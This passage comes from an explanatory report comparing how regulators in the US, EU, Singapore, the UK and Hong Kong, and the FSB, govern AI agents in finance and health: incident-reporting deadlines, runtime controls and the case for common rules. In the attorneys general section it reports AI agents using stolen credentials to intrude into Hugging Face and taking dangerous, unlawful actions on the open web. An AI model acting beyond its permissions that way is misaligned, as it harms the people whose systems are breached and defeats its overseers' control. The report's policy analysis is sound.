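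Among other cases, New York requires a firm to report a cybersecurity event that affects it when the firm has to notify any other government body. Because the bank has to tell its federal regulator, it also has to tell the state. A nationally chartered bank would not be subject to the New York regulation.

Maiti describes HIPAA's limit as 60 days from the unauthorised disclosure, but the 60 days run from discovery. If the agent had been leaking records since 1 January, Maiti's version would have given the insurer until 2 March, one day after it discovered the leak. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the firm would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so a firm cannot gain time by ignoring warnings. If a behaviour monitor had raised an alert on 15 February and nobody had read it, the insurer's 60 days might have started then.

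The list could also change if there is no attacker. HIPAA and EU data protection law cover accidental disclosures, and DORA covers unplanned failures as well as attacks. New York's definition requires an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system or to disrupt or misuse it, so the group's lawyers might argue about whether an agent's mistake counts.

To meet these deadlines, the group needs to know which company each exposed record belonged to and where the customer lived. If the shared agent logs only "3,000 records sent", staff could spend Monday evening working out whether the Irish bank was involved. The group should also record separately when staff became aware of the incident, when they classified it and when they decided it was reportable.

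### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong

Financial authorities also differ in whether they write separate expectations for AI and whether those expectations cover agents.

| Jurisdiction | Main approach | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Guidance for banks and examiners, alongside older binding rules | SR 26-2 excludes them, while the OCC's framework for examiners includes them |
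| European Union | Binding laws on AI and on technology in finance | The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk uses, while DORA covers a firm's agents whatever they do |
| Singapore | One set of guidelines for all financial firms | Included, with further guidance possible |
| United Kingdom | Existing rules on consumers, accountability and model risk | No separate rulebook |
| Hong Kong | Circulars on generative AI | Depends on the use, with human review for sensitive ones |

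#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every AI technology, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), and let firms adjust their controls to the risk. They are supervisory guidance rather than binding rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

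A US bank can treat an AI agent as outside SR 26-2 because the technology is new, but a Singapore bank cannot do the same under the AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). The Singapore bank also remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

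Singapore has also gone further than most in addressing runtime controls directly. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework for agents that carry out financial tasks. Firms may use it, but it lacks the authority of the October guidelines.

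#### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how UK firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including those that require firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and those that make named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm. If a bank's agent gives customers misleading answers, the authority can ask which manager was responsible without deciding whether the agent counts as a model or as high-risk AI.

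The Bank of England's supervisory arm has applied model risk principles to larger banks since May 2024. Unlike SR 26-2, these principles do not exclude generative AI. The disadvantage of the UK approach is that each firm has to work out for itself what a general duty means for a log or a stop switch.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's regulators have issued circulars on particular uses of AI. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep people in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. In November 2024, the Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice from language models as high-risk and called for a person to check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client.

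This instruction is clearer than most US guidance, and a gateway could enforce it by holding each message until a reviewer approves it. Human review limits how much advice a firm can give, because reviewers can read only so many messages an hour. Experiments on human reviewers suggest they would miss some errors.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, four of its 12 practices concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern individual AI systems: risk assessment, selection, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and suppliers.

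The practices are voluntary. The Board's June consultation report called them a "menu", and smaller firms may use only the parts relevant to them. But the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors across jurisdictions and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. An examiner could therefore ask a New York bank about practices that no US authority has adopted.

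The practices on human oversight address a problem that Hong Kong's circulars leave unresolved. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June recommendations as a response to the limits of human review at scale. Using AI to monitor agents would let a bank check far more actions, but the monitoring system would need broad access, as Maiti's auditing agent did, and could have the same weaknesses as the agents it monitors.

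The Board did not develop the June version of the practices to address risks from frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although some of the practices would help (Orrick, 2026). Two months later, the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers to caution them about the risks of frontier AI (FSB, 2026). The final report added material on agents, but following it may not prepare a firm for an attacker with a frontier model.

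### Firms that fall between regimes

#### Non-bank lenders

A finance company that offers the same loan as a bank must give a refused applicant the same reasons, but SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework are not written for finance companies. Under the Safeguards Rule, if someone obtains unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without permission, the finance company must tell the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days of discovering it. A bank must report within 36 hours, but only if the incident is disruptive. The finance company could therefore have a federal deadline for reporting a leak that causes no disruption, even if the bank has none.

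State licensing fills part of the gap in the United States. In the EU, DORA's list of financial firms does not include lenders as such, so DORA may not cover a consumer lender that is not a bank and needs no other listed licence. The AI Act would still treat that lender's credit-scoring system as high-risk.

International guidance is less useful to these firms. During its consultation, the FSB asked specifically for more case studies of non-banks, and FINOS suggested that the FSB develop them with open-source groups.

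#### Technology suppliers

A supplier's duties can depend on its customer's industry. If its agent handles patient data for a hospital, the supplier is a business associate, so HIPAA applies to it directly and it must notify the hospital of a breach. If the same agent handles loan files for a bank, the supplier's duties come mainly from the contract. That contract should require prompt notice of leaks, because the federal duty to report disruptions may not cover them.

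#### Small firms

Exemptions for small firms can leave them unable to meet the duties that still apply. New York exempts firms below certain limits on staff, revenue or assets from its requirements for audit trails and penetration tests, but not from its requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. A broker with 12 employees could therefore have to report that its agent exposed customer data without having a log that shows which customers were affected. Keeping basic logs of the agent's data access would be sensible for such a firm, even though the regulation does not require them.

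### The attorneys general's appeal and the evidence of harm

Twenty-six attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, sent Congress a letter dated 23 September 2026 urging it to regulate AI immediately. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that New York's Letitia James led the group. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system".

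According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), the group wants any federal law to include:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards
- a uniform, government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development
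- protection for state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal ones

The group bases part of its case on harm that has already happened. Its letter cites the intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had taken dangerous and unlawful actions on the open web.

The threat to the financial system is a prediction. The intrusions involved AI developers' test agents, and a bank's payment agent normally has different tools and permissions. The prediction is reasonable enough to justify precautions, because banks hold credentials worth stealing, but the incidents do not show how likely a financial crisis is.

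The same distinction applies in health care and insurance. Maiti demonstrated a weakness by finding exposed keys, but reports no patient data leaking through them. The life insurer in the FSB's case study likewise found weaknesses in its agents during testing. Neither case shows that differences between two sets of rules harmed a patient or customer. The clearest effects of those differences are duplicated reporting and events that count under one regime but not another.

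### Should the rules be the same?

The case for common rules is strongest for reporting. After the leak in the example, the group's staff have to describe one event to several authorities while they are still trying to contain it. Common definitions would free some of them to work on containment and would let authorities compare incidents. At present, a leak that disrupts nothing could appear in the health department's figures but not among the reports under the 36-hour rule, so anyone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that agents are safer in banks than in hospitals.

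The same reasoning supports the shared controls that FINOS wants. A vendor that sells to a bank, an insurer and a hospital could build one log instead of three, with a case number, the agent's permissions and the outcome of each check.

The argument against common rules is that industries face different harms. Requiring every control to fail closed would protect payments but could delay emergency treatment. A common 36-hour notification limit might be too long for a payment system that other banks depend on, and too short for a hospital that has to identify the patients affected by a breach before writing to them.

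Common rules also spread mistakes. If every authority had copied SR 26-2, none of their model guidance would cover agents. Because they did not, Singapore's guidelines and the US state supervisors' examination guide now give firms some guidance on agents, and other authorities can see whether the broader approach is workable. But authorities learn from these differences only if they look at the results, and in the meantime firms bear the cost of complying with different rules.

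The attorneys general ask for federal standards and a uniform response to incidents, but they also want states to keep their own laws. Such a federal minimum would help customers in states with weak rules. It would be less help to a firm that operates in all 50 states, which would still have to track any stricter state rules.

Authorities could agree on how firms describe an incident without agreeing on every deadline or control. The FSB took this approach in April 2025 with a common format for reporting operational incidents, which authorities may adopt while keeping their own triggers and time limits. For the group in the example, staff could enter the time of discovery, the companies involved and the number of customers once, then send each authority the parts it needs. Reports of AI incidents would need a few more fields, such as the agent's permissions at the time and which runtime control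 failed. Decisions about when a control should fail open, or who must approve an action, are better left to each industry, because a mistake harms a hospital patient and a borrower in different ways.
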